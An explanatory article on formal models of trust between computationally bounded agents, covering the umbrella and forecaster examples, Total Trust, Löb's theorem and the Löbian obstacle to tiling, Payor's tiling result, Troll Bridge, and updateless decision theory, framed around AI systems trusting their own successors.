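# Formal models of trust and communication between computationally bounded agents

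## What does it mean for one bounded agent to trust another?

Formal models of trust between computationally bounded agents describe when an agent with limited time, memory or computing power should leave a decision to another, and what the two can achieve by exchanging messages. These models belong partly to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty, and partly to game theory, which studies agents whose choices affect one another. The trusting agent is called the trustor, and the agent it trusts is called the trustee. The two may be the same agent at different times. For example, a person who puts the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom does not trust their morning self to get up if the clock is within reach.

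Much of the recent work comes from research on AI safety, where one worry is that a system able to alter itself might remove its own safeguards. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) list four relations that a theory of trust might cover. An AI system may trust its later self, a person may trust an AI system, and an AI system may trust people enough to leave their decisions alone. The fourth is between agents in general, where trust in one's own later decisions serves as a test of rationality. Demski et al. concede that their theorems are far from giving practical advice on any of the four.

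### Expected utility, policies and priors

An observation is whatever an agent takes in before it chooses, including anything it remembers. An action is one of the options open to the agent after that observation. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive, including those it never receives. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it takes a given observation into account. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the possible utilities.

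Suppose that someone hears a forecast, "wet" or "dry", and then decides whether to take an umbrella. Out of 100 typical days, it rains on 30. The forecast is "wet" on 24 of those and on 14 of the 70 dry days. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 8 in any weather, while going without it has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a rainy day. Of the four possible policies, always carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, never carrying it 7, carrying it only after a "wet" forecast 8.64, and carrying it only after a "dry" forecast 6.36. Under this prior, following the forecast is therefore the best policy.

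A person who hears the forecast and then recalculates reaches the same answer. After "wet" the chance of rain is 24 in 38, so going without the umbrella is worth only about 3.7, and after "dry" it is worth about 9. The two methods can disagree when an agent's response to one observation affects what happens after another, for instance because somebody has predicted that response.

### Three ways of being bounded

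With two possible observations there are four policies, which anyone can compare by hand, but with forty there are about a trillion. Standard decision theory nevertheless assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent can carry out every relevant computation and knows every relevant mathematical truth. Theorists have dropped this assumption in three ways.

One approach, which goes back to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, is to make an agent's utility depend on the computation it uses. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, imagine an agent who must say whether a number is prime. A right answer earns 1,000 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000, and "pass" earns 1 dollar. Many people would pass unless the number was easy. In the model, the agent chooses an algorithm rather than an answer, and its utility depends partly on properties of the algorithm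 such as running time. In a scaled-down version, a correct answer is worth 10, passing is worth 1, and overrunning a deadline subtracts 10, so a late correct answer is worth 0. An algorithm that is always right but has only a two-thirds chance of finishing in time is then worth about 6.7, so the agent should run it. If that chance fell below one in ten, the agent should pass. To represent the agent's doubts, the model has to include "impossible" states of the world, such as ones in which a composite number is prime.

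When computation lowers a bounded agent's utility, a message can also help by shortening a computation, even if it tells the agent nothing new about the matter it cares about. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a valuable secret in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits tells an agent nothing about the secret, so the usual measure of the value of information is zero. But it cuts the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million, so an agent that loses utility with every attempt would pay for those digits.

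A different approach, which Halpern and colleagues trace to the game theorist Abraham Neyman, puts no penalty on computation but restricts the agent to a class of programs. The usual class is finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states that change state as inputs arrive and have no other memory. In a model of Wilson's that they review, an automaton receives noisy signals about whether the world is in a good or a bad state, and must act when the signals stop. The best automaton of a given size exhibits belief polarisation, in which the same evidence can lead two agents with different starting opinions to opposite conclusions. Penalising the agent for each piece of evidence it reads has a similar result, since an agent that is already confident enough stops reading. In both models, this behaviour is optimal given the limit on memory or the penalty for reading.

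The central models of trust in this subject mostly rest on computational uncertainty, also called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not had time to compute. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of an agent choosing between 0.6 for certain and a payment equal to the binary digit of π in position 10^100. Orthodox theory recommends computing the digit, which is very likely infeasible. If nobody with realistic resources can predict such digits better than chance, it is sensible to value the digit at one half and take the 0.6. Ordinary probability theory does not justify that value, because the definition of π already determines the digit. Logical inductors, introduced in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016), are algorithms that assign probabilities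 to such unproved statements.

Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory of bounded agents could determine the right odds for a single bet on an open mathematical question. Their criterion requires only that an agent who meets many bets on digits of π learn in the long run to value them at one half. The agent may still bet quite badly early in its learning, which matters to anyone who must decide whether to trust it at that stage.

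### When the reasoning is part of the world

Unlimited computing power would not remove every difficulty. In another problem from Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky one. The risky option gives 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, picks the safe option, and 0 otherwise. If an omniscient agent knew it would pick the safe option, it would also know that the risky option gives 1, so it would switch. If it knew it would pick the risky option, it would know that this option gives 0, so it would switch back. No agent can choose optimally here while knowing in advance what it will choose. The example is artificial, but any game between agents who reason about each other involves the same kind of self-reference.

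*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces problems like this to picturing the agent as outside the world it acts on. The paper contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in it can change how he thinks. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than the world she has to model, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. The paper calls agents in Emmy's position embedded.

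An embedded agent can have trouble evaluating even a trivial choice if it is certain what it will do. Suppose it can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and it knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the ten. To evaluate taking the five, it would calculate the probability of each outcome given that it takes the five. This requires dividing by the probability that it takes the five, which is zero, so the result is undefined. Some uncertainty about its own choices is therefore useful, because it keeps that probability above zero.

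Emmy's last feature bears most directly on trust. If an agent's reasoning is a physical process, its actions can affect that process. In the umbrella problem, an action affects utility only through the weather and the walk. An embedded agent's action may also damage its memory, rewrite its program or cut off a calculation halfway, and so change what the agent does later. An action that deliberately changes the agent's behaviour at another decision point is a self-modification. Disruption is the broader case in which an action, deliberately or not, prevents a computation from producing the output it otherwise would have. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting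 the agent's computation.

A planning program on a delivery van's computer, for example, must choose a route today and make a more valuable decision tomorrow, such as which of two long contracts the firm should accept. It doesn't have time to work out tomorrow's decision today. Some routes are rough enough to damage the computer, and others lead past a depot where technicians reset every machine that comes in. Either event could make tomorrow's computation go wrong. Today's program is the trustor and tomorrow's program is the trustee. How much the program should give up today to protect tomorrow's computation depends on how likely it estimates a disruption to be, which routes would cause one, and how a disruption would affect the contract decision.

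### Three senses of trust

The word "trust" has at least three formal meanings in this literature.

| Sense | The trustor trusts the trustee when | What the model must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Non-modification | it does not prefer any available change to how the trustee decides | the set of possible changes |
| Deference | it expects the trustee's choice to be at least as good as any fixed option it could impose | the questions on which the trustee decides |
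| Reliance | it makes itself vulnerable, expecting the trustee not to exploit this | both players' actions and payoffs |

Demski and colleagues define trust as non-modification. They divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. *Coherent Care* (2026), a later essay by Demski, groups such moments together because an agent is centrally a collection of related decisions that share a purpose. One agent-moment trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. In that case, no action that changes the trustee's decisions has higher expected utility than the best action that leaves them alone. In the simplest models, a change forces a fixed response to a particular observation. For example, the van's program might write into its own code today, "accept the first contract, whatever you work out". An agent that trusts its later selves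 in this sense has no motive to remove the properties that the available changes would remove, and Demski and colleagues say that those properties tile.

The definition means little without the set of changes. If a trustor can do nothing to the trustee, or can only do harm, it trusts the trustee trivially. Demski points out in *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners, that trust is also too easy when the trustor can foresee the trustee's every action. The van's program cannot foresee its later choice, because it would have to do tomorrow's computation today.

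The standard setting for trust as reliance is the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount grows before it arrives, and the second player decides how much to return. The first player cannot alter the second, who has their own interests. The key feature is the first player's exposure to loss. *Humans and AI based communication and reasoning in complex adversarial domains* adopts a similar idea of trust from outside game theory, in which a trusting agent is willing to be vulnerable to another.

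Economists can measure trust (how far people make themselves vulnerable to others) separately from trustworthiness (how well those others behave), and the two need not respond alike. In an online experiment, Werner and Andres (2024, *Destructive Communication*) varied how polarised participants were and whether they could communicate. Communication usually raises trust, but among sufficiently polarised participants it did not, and it made them less trustworthy. A substantial fraction of these participants used their messages to dwell on the polarisation.

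### Deference and Total Trust

Philosophers have developed the fullest accounts of trust as deference. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert's opinions settle one's decisions. The expert contributes only probabilities, and the delegated choice is the one that maximises the trustor's own utility according to those probabilities. The definition therefore does not cover a brilliant adviser who would use the decision for private ends.

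The older rule, called Reflection, is to adopt the expert's probabilities exactly once they are known. It fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose either *a* or *b* is true, and the trustor considers them equally likely. The expert gives *a* a probability of 0.9 if *a* is true, and gives *b* a probability of 0.8 if *b* is true. A trustor who learns that the expert's probability for *a* is 0.9 can infer that *a* is true, and so becomes certain of it rather than 90% confident, which violates Reflection. Yet the trustor should still let this expert decide. On a bet that wins or loses 1, the expert always picks the winning side, while the trustor choosing alone has an expected gain of 0. If the expert had instead given the truth a probability of 0.2 in both cases, delegating would lose 1 every time.

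Dorst and colleagues replace Reflection with a condition they call Total Trust. Write E(X) for the trustor's expected value of some quantity X, and F(X) for the trustee's. Total Trust requires, for every quantity X and every threshold *t*, that

E(X | F(X) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

In words, given that the trustee's estimate of a quantity is at least *t*, the trustor's estimate is also at least *t*. The quantity may be rainfall in millimetres or the profit from a contract.

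Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust holds exactly when the trustor values the trustee's choices, that is, when for every menu of options the trustor expects the trustee's choice to be at least as good as any single option on the menu. If Total Trust fails for some X and *t*, the trustor does not value the trustee's choice from a menu containing only X and a fixed sum slightly below *t*. When the sum is close enough to *t*, the trustee picks X exactly when they estimate it at *t* or more. In those cases the trustor expects X to be worth less than the sum, and so would rather take the sum than delegate. For the converse, Dorst and colleagues start from a menu on which the trustor expects delegation to do worse than some fixed option. They then construct a quantity that the trustee estimates at some positive *t* or more only in cases where the trustor knows it to be zero, which violates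 Total Trust.

The condition has to cover all quantities, not just the probabilities of propositions. Dorst had conjectured that a condition on probabilities alone would be enough, but Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson used a computer-aided search to find a counterexample. It has three possible worlds and a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13. The expert favours the gamble in every world, yet the trustor, who satisfies the weaker condition, expects it to lose 0.26.

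The theorem assumes that both parties' opinions are proper probability functions over a finite set of possibilities. A bounded agent halfway through a long calculation may not have opinions of this kind.

Deference and non-modification are not equivalent, even when the trustee is a better judge than the trustor. The blog post *Local Trust*, which popularises the work of Dorst and colleagues, describes a forecaster, Alice, who always gives rain a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. She is right whenever she is certain and well calibrated when she says 25%, but when she says 75%, it rains only 70% of the time. The trustor knows all this and still satisfies Total Trust about rain. Before hearing the forecast, the trustor would let Alice decide on any bet about rain.

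A bet that wins 28 dollars if it rains and loses 72 if it does not is worth accepting only if the chance of rain exceeds 72%. Alice says 100% one time in fifteen and 75% one time in three, and she accepts the bet in both cases. Her 100% forecasts add 28/15, or about 1.87 dollars, to the expected result. Her 75% forecasts lose 2 dollars each on average, which subtracts about 0.67. The trustor defers to Alice because delegating is worth 1.20 dollars, while always refusing is worth nothing and always accepting loses 32. But a trustor who could also change Alice's decision procedure so that she refuses whenever her forecast is 75% would do so, raising the value of her choices to 1.87 dollars.

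If the only changes the trustor could make were "always accept" and "always refuse", it would leave Alice alone, and the two senses of trust would agree. They differ once the trustor can change Alice's response to one observation and keep her other responses. Similarly, the van's program may expect tomorrow's choice of contract to be better than any it could commit to today, and still want to correct a bias that it already knows tomorrow's reasoning will have.

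## Why is it hard for an agent to prove that its successor can be trusted?

The trustor in the forecasting example knew how often Alice had been right. An agent that builds a successor has no such record, because the successor has not yet decided anything. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), the first formal approach to this problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff required a proof instead. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action meets a fixed criterion, such as achieving a goal. Building a successor and rewriting its own program are actions, so the agent must prove that they meet the criterion too.

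Suppose the van's program may do only what it can prove will keep the firm solvent. It could install a faster version of itself that chooses contracts under the same rule. The program can confirm from the code that the new version will sign only contracts it has proved safe. But if both versions reason from the same axioms, the program cannot prove that installing the new version is safe.

### The Vingean principle

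The difficulty would disappear if the program could predict which contract the new version will sign, and check that contract. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not allow this. Their Vingean principle, as Demski and colleagues restate it, is that a tiling result must allow for a trustor that cannot predict what the trustee will do. The trustor then has to base its trust on general properties of the trustee. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what a greater intelligence would do.

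An agent builds a smarter successor to find actions that the agent could not have found. If the agent could predict those actions in detail, it could take them itself. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a self-improving agent has to reason about its smarter successors abstractly.

In a formal proof, this means that the agent may refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, according to *Vingean reflection*, an article on the idea. Quantifiers are phrases such as "for every action" and "there is an action". The van's program may try to prove that any contract the new version signs will be safe, but it may not assume that the new version will sign a particular contract. The article compares this with a chess player who decides to think for another minute. The player cannot know what those thoughts will be, but expects them to aim at winning.

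### Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system for the whole numbers. Since sentences and proofs can be coded as numbers, PA can express statements about what it proves. Logicians write □φ for "the system has a proof of φ", and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. A system is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and sound if everything it proves is true.

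It might seem harmless for a system to prove □φ → φ, that is, "if I have a proof of φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem shows how seldom a system can do so. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the version for PA:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

A system can therefore prove □φ → φ, the statement that φ is true if the system proves it, only if the system also proves φ. When φ is ⊥, this implication means that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

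The proof uses three facts about provability. If the system proves A, it also proves □A. It proves that □A implies □□A. And it proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. The proof also needs a sentence L equivalent to □L → φ, or "if L is provable, then φ". Gödel's coding lets us construct such a sentence. Now suppose the system proves □φ → φ.

1. L implies □L → φ, and the system can prove this. It can therefore also prove that □L implies □(□L → φ).
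2. It follows that □L implies □□L → □φ.
3. But □L also implies □□L, so □L implies □φ.
4. By the supposition, □φ implies φ. So □L implies φ.
5. The statement "□L implies φ" is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. It therefore also proves □L, and from that it derives φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the theorem as a limit on self-trust, because a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement.

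The limit also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same three conditions. A logic of knowledge normally has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the logic can also form sentences like L, Löb's theorem makes every sentence provable, including contradictions. A logic of belief has the same problem even if it assumes only that the agent does not believe a contradiction. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this result.

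### A successor with the same axioms

Let agent 1 and its successor, agent 2, both reason in a system T. Each takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to a goal G. Before switching on agent 2, agent 1 must therefore prove that doing so leads to G.

1. Agent 1 reads agent 2's code and proves that agent 2 will take some action *b* for which T proves "if agent 2 takes *b*, then G".
2. Agent 1 does not know which action *b* will be. To conclude that G will follow, it needs a general principle that whenever T proves "if agent 2 takes *b*, then G", this statement is true.
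3. For each *b*, the principle has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "if agent 2 takes *b*, then G".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if T proves φ. Agent 1 would therefore need a proof of φ for every action agent 2 might take, including disastrous ones. For a disastrous action, this would mean proving that agent 2 never takes it, and so that T never yields a mistaken proof that it is safe.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It arises even when agent 1 knows agent 2's code completely. The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, illustrates this with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved A, which would permit the machine to act. The machine knows exactly how the assistant reasons but cannot infer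 A from the report. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the proof will pass. The machine has the same problem with its own reasoning. It may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, but it cannot infer A from that, and the proof of A itself may be too long to write down.

Letting the machine treat "A is provable" as permission to do whatever A permits would deal with the assistant's report, but not with other cases Weaver gives. The machine may prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or it may prove that every individual case of a general rule is provable, without being able to prove the rule. For instance, PA can prove that, for each number *n*, it has a proof that *n* is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If PA could conclude from this that no number codes such a proof, it would have proved its own consistency.

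Weaver's own repair adds a predicate, "assertible", which roughly means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and the machine may act on A if it proves that A is assertible. To avoid Löb's theorem, the system lacks the general rule that assertible sentences are true. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical sentence and never proves that one is assertible. This settles the cases with the assistant. A successor that acts for itself is harder, because the first agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggests, among other options, avoiding this by letting the second agent prove theorems but not act.

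### Weaker successors

Agent 1 could also reason in a stronger system than its successor. Call the original system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can license a successor that uses T₀, because T₁ includes the principle it needs. But T₀ does not include this principle about itself, so the successor cannot license another agent that uses T₀.

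Adding more principles postpones the problem. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a successor with T₉₉, which can have one with T₉₈, and so on, with weaker axioms each time. After a hundred generations, the agent has T₀ and cannot license a successor with the same axioms. If the van's program replaced itself every night, it would reach this point in a little over three months.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents, each of which can justify switching on the next, without their deductive power ever falling below a set level. Weaver calls these constructions clever but nonstandard, and offers another that uses constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one larger than the next. The equations relating them are consistent because any finite number of them can hold together, even though ordinary whole numbers cannot go down by one forever. Before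 acting, the first agent must prove that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on), and its successor must prove this for κ₂. The successor's test has one layer fewer, so it looks stricter, which lets the first agent approve the successor's actions. But the two tests are effectively equivalent because the constants have no definite values.

Weaver doubts that the problem of delegated action, as posed, has any standard solution. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a list from a later workshop, also calls the existing solutions unsatisfactory, even though they solve the example problems they were tried on.

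### Payor's tiling result

James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, gets past the obstacle in a simpler setting. (The result is separate from Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem that bears on proof-based cooperation between programs.) Someone asks a computer program X one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program, Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

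The program should accept the chocolate, and so should every successor it accepts, every successor those accept, and so on. A program could achieve this by refusing all successors or by accepting only exact copies of itself, but Payor wants one that accepts a broad range of successors.

Call a program good if every program in every finite chain of successors that begins with it accepts the chocolate. Payor's first program, Bot, accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y as its successor exactly when a system T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, Bot is good. But Bot accepts a copy of itself only if T proves good(Bot), which is equivalent to:

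for every X, □good(X) → good(X).

Let X be a program that refuses chocolate. T can prove that X is not good, so good(X) is equivalent to ⊥ in T. If T proved good(Bot), it would therefore prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove a contradiction. So if T is consistent, Bot rejects itself.

Payor changes what the program has to prove. Let good\*(X) mean that X accepts the chocolate and that, for every successor Y it accepts, T proves good\*(Y). The definition is circular, but it refers to itself only inside a statement about what T proves, and the technique that produces the sentence L works here too. The new program, Bot\*, accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y exactly when T proves good\*(Y). For Bot\* itself, the condition becomes:

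for every Y, □good\*(Y) → □good\*(Y).

This is trivially true, so T proves it and Bot\* accepts itself. Bot\* has to prove only that each later successor will come with a proof of safety, not that all those proofs will be correct.

The proofs may still be incorrect. Concluding from good\*(X) that a whole chain accepts the chocolate requires assuming that T is sound and applying that assumption at each link. The programmer may assume that T is sound, but Bot\* cannot prove it. If T were inconsistent, Bot\* would accept every program, including those that refuse chocolate, and T would still prove good\*(Bot\*). Payor's result therefore shows that an agent can keep a rule across generations without first proving that its axioms are reliable.

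Payor proves that Bot\* accepts every successor that Bot accepted, and that it also accepts Bot. Bot\* rejects a program that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists. Approving that program would require inferring within T that a proof exists from a proof of its existence, and Löb's theorem blocks the general form of this inference too. Payor says the change is brittle and tailored to the problem, since it adds a □ just before a step that was already a search for proofs. A commenter had proposed the idea 13 years earlier. Payor suspects that the trouble comes from using one proof of fixed length to justify trust in future proofs of any length, but has no clear explanation for this.

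In the discussion, one reader proposed replacing proof with very high probability. Each generation would show that the next one is almost certain to accept the chocolate, and the permitted risk would shrink fast enough to keep the whole chain nearly safe. If the risks were 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, they would add up to at most 2%. Payor agreed that a realistic setting might call for something like this, but asked why anyone should trust the probabilities. Logical inductors trust their later probabilities in the long run, but as Payor understands the guarantee, it still allows a finite amount of bad behaviour along the way.

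Another reader objected that equations like the one for good\* usually have infinitely many solutions, so Bot\* might distrust a program that used a different one. The reader withdrew the objection because of Löb's theorem. If T proves that two versions of good\* always agree, then T proves that a program satisfies one version exactly when it proves that the program satisfies the other, so by their definitions the two versions do agree. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves that if the versions provably agree, they agree. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that they agree.

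### Troll Bridge

Löb's theorem can also make an agent reject a good action of its own. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a decision problem in which this happens, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse path through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the simplest version, taking the stream has utility 0, and crossing the bridge has utility 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if not.

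The agent searches for proofs in PA of statements such as "if I cross, the utility is 10", and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. If it finds no proof that favours crossing, it takes the stream. PA can prove that crossing is a disaster, as follows.

1. Suppose that PA proves "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10", and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Given its program, the agent crosses only if PA has also proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.
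3. PA has then proved two different utilities for an action that the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. This argument shows that if PA proves "crossing gives −10", then crossing does give −10. PA can carry out the argument itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gives −10.

The agent can also prove that the stream gives 0, so it takes the stream. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. He doesn't object to the choice itself, because an agent that acts only on proof cannot show that PA is consistent, and so cannot show that the bridge is safe.

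Refusing to cross looks wrong when the agent uses probabilities. An agent that is 99% sure its logic is consistent should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Suppose it also follows the chicken rule, which requires it to take any action that it is certain it will not take. The rule ensures that a consistent agent is never certain of its own choice beforehand, so the agent avoids the division by zero in the choice between the five- and ten-dollar bills. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of this rule, the same argument makes the agent certain that crossing gives −10, and it refuses to cross. It would refuse even if the explosion did only a millionth of a unit of harm, so caution about a large loss cannot explain the refusal.

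Stuart, a commenter, objected that the argument depends on the agent's default action, because the proof fails for an agent that crosses when its search finds nothing. Demski replied that the troll could change too, since it is meant to punish any crossing for a bad reason. That reply weakens the example somewhat, because almost any way of reasoning does badly in an environment that punishes it. This complaint doesn't apply to the original troll, which reacts only to whether PA is consistent. The agent cannot affect that, and an agent that simply crossed would get 10.

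The key premise is about how the agent imagines an action. To evaluate crossing, it adds "I cross" to what it knows and draws every conclusion it can, including conclusions about its own reasoning. This lets it infer "my logic is inconsistent" from "I cross despite a proof that crossing is bad". It could not make that inference if it held the consistency of its logic fixed while comparing actions, as a person holds the weather fixed when deciding whether to take an umbrella, and Löb's theorem would then not apply.

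Demski compares the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by treating it as evidence about the world. In a standard counterexample, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. In the same way, the agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of faulty logic.

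One reader found this sensible, since an agent that would cross only if it had gone wrong has good reason not to cross. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who assumes that only a mad player would make a certain move. The player expects that, after making the move, they would play the rest of the game madly, so they reject it without examining it. The move then looks mad only because the player avoids it. The reader asked for a case in which this could happen in real chess, and Demski did not claim that such cases are common. They are useful for testing theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

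The chicken rule is also hard to drop. An agent that can prove it will not take the ten-dollar bill can prove anything about what would happen if it did, because a conditional with a false first part is true. It might prove that the bill would be worthless if taken, leave it for that reason, and so make the conditional true. Learning from experience does not reliably help either. Demski describes an agent using a logical inductor that may cross the bridge safely for many rounds, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the argument against crossing and stops. An agent that learns by trial and error and proves nothing can still cross if its initial estimate of the payoff from crossing is high enough.

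*Math for AI safety* describes a bounded form of Löb's theorem for programs that search for proofs only up to a limit, so limiting the search would not automatically remove the problem. Small details of the search can still matter. In *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, agents can quit, continue or explode, and self-trust fails if they have to consider exploding before they reach the right conclusion about continuing.

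### Löb's theorem and probability

The agent at Troll Bridge used probabilities but still gave certainty to whatever its logic proved. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem can fail for a system that reasons about itself using probability instead of provability. Suppose such a system can reason about the probabilities it assigns, and let □φ mean that it gives φ a probability of at least 1/2. If Löb's theorem still held, any system that proved □φ → φ would also prove φ.

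Let φ be 0 = 1. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that it gives the negation of 0 = 1 a probability above 1/2. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 1/2. It can therefore prove that □(0 = 1) is false, and hence that □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is true. But it does not prove 0 = 1, so the probabilistic version of the theorem fails.

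The usual proof fails at the step from □L to □□L. A system of this kind can determine its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small but nonzero margin. If it assigns L a probability of 0.9, it may be able to prove only that the probability is at least 0.8999. That bound is slightly too low for the next step if L refers to a threshold of 0.9.

Löb's theorem may also not apply to reasoning from arguments that fall short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimators that revise their estimates as they receive new arguments. If such an estimator learns that there is a good argument for a quantity being large, it should raise its estimate before seeing the argument. The paper suggests that this kind of self-trust is plausible, because Löb's theorem does not seem to rule it out, but does not prove that it is possible.

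Avoiding Löb's theorem doesn't show that a successor will choose well. The van's program might prove that the new version will never assign high probability to 0 = 1, without proving anything about which contracts it will sign. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not prove a positive tiling result. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about related work from the same year, Yudkowsky also warned that the obstacle remained. Researchers still needed a version of the theory that a computer could run, and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

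## When does an expected-utility maximiser leave its later decisions alone?

Armstrong's observation left open whether an agent that reasons with probabilities would leave its later selves alone. Demski and colleagues answer with three theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent responds to its present observation with the action that has the highest expected utility under its prior. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009, and Demski and colleagues know of no earlier published tiling theorem for it. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

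### Counterfactual mugging

The standard argument for UDT uses a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows all this. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), with stakes of 100 and 10,000 dollars.

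Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this knows that paying can only lose it money, so it refuses. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. UDT evaluates policies using the prior, under which heads and tails are equally likely. A policy of paying is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 dollars, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays.

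The agent that refuses does not trust its later self. Before the toss, it expects a policy of paying to be worth 45 dollars, but it knows it will refuse if the coin lands heads. If it could, it would therefore rewrite its own code to make itself pay. A UDT agent has no reason to do this because it will pay anyway.

Threats raise the same difficulty. Under mutually assured destruction, each side deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. An agent that updates will not retaliate after an attack if doing so would leave it worse off, so it would want a way to commit itself beforehand.

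An agent that follows UDT can still learn from evidence. In another version of the problem, the coin is biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and the agent watches some demonstration flips first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should estimate the chance of heads from them and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row the estimate is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. But if Omega considers how likely the agent would be to pay across all the flips it might have seen, the agent should pay no matter which flips it sees. UDT therefore acts as if it had updated on the flips only when Omega's prediction takes them as given.

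### One action at a time, or the whole policy

Write π for the agent's policy, π(o) for the action it takes after observation o, and E(u | …) for expected utility under the prior, given some condition. "Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time:

π(o) = argmax over actions a of E(u | π(o) = a).

For each available action a, the agent calculates the expected utility under its prior if its response to o were a. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The formula refers to π on both sides, but this is not a serious problem because a program can contain a description of itself.

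The second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π = argmax over policies q of E(u | π = q).

In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) writes out both versions of the theory with a function that Dai called a mathematical intuition. This function gives the probability that the other programs in the world will behave in a particular way if the agent responds to a given input with a given output. In UDT 1.1, the function takes the agent's complete table of inputs and outputs instead of a single input and output.

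Dai introduced UDT 1.1 in 2010 because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks an agent to press either a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it will get 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 dollars if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

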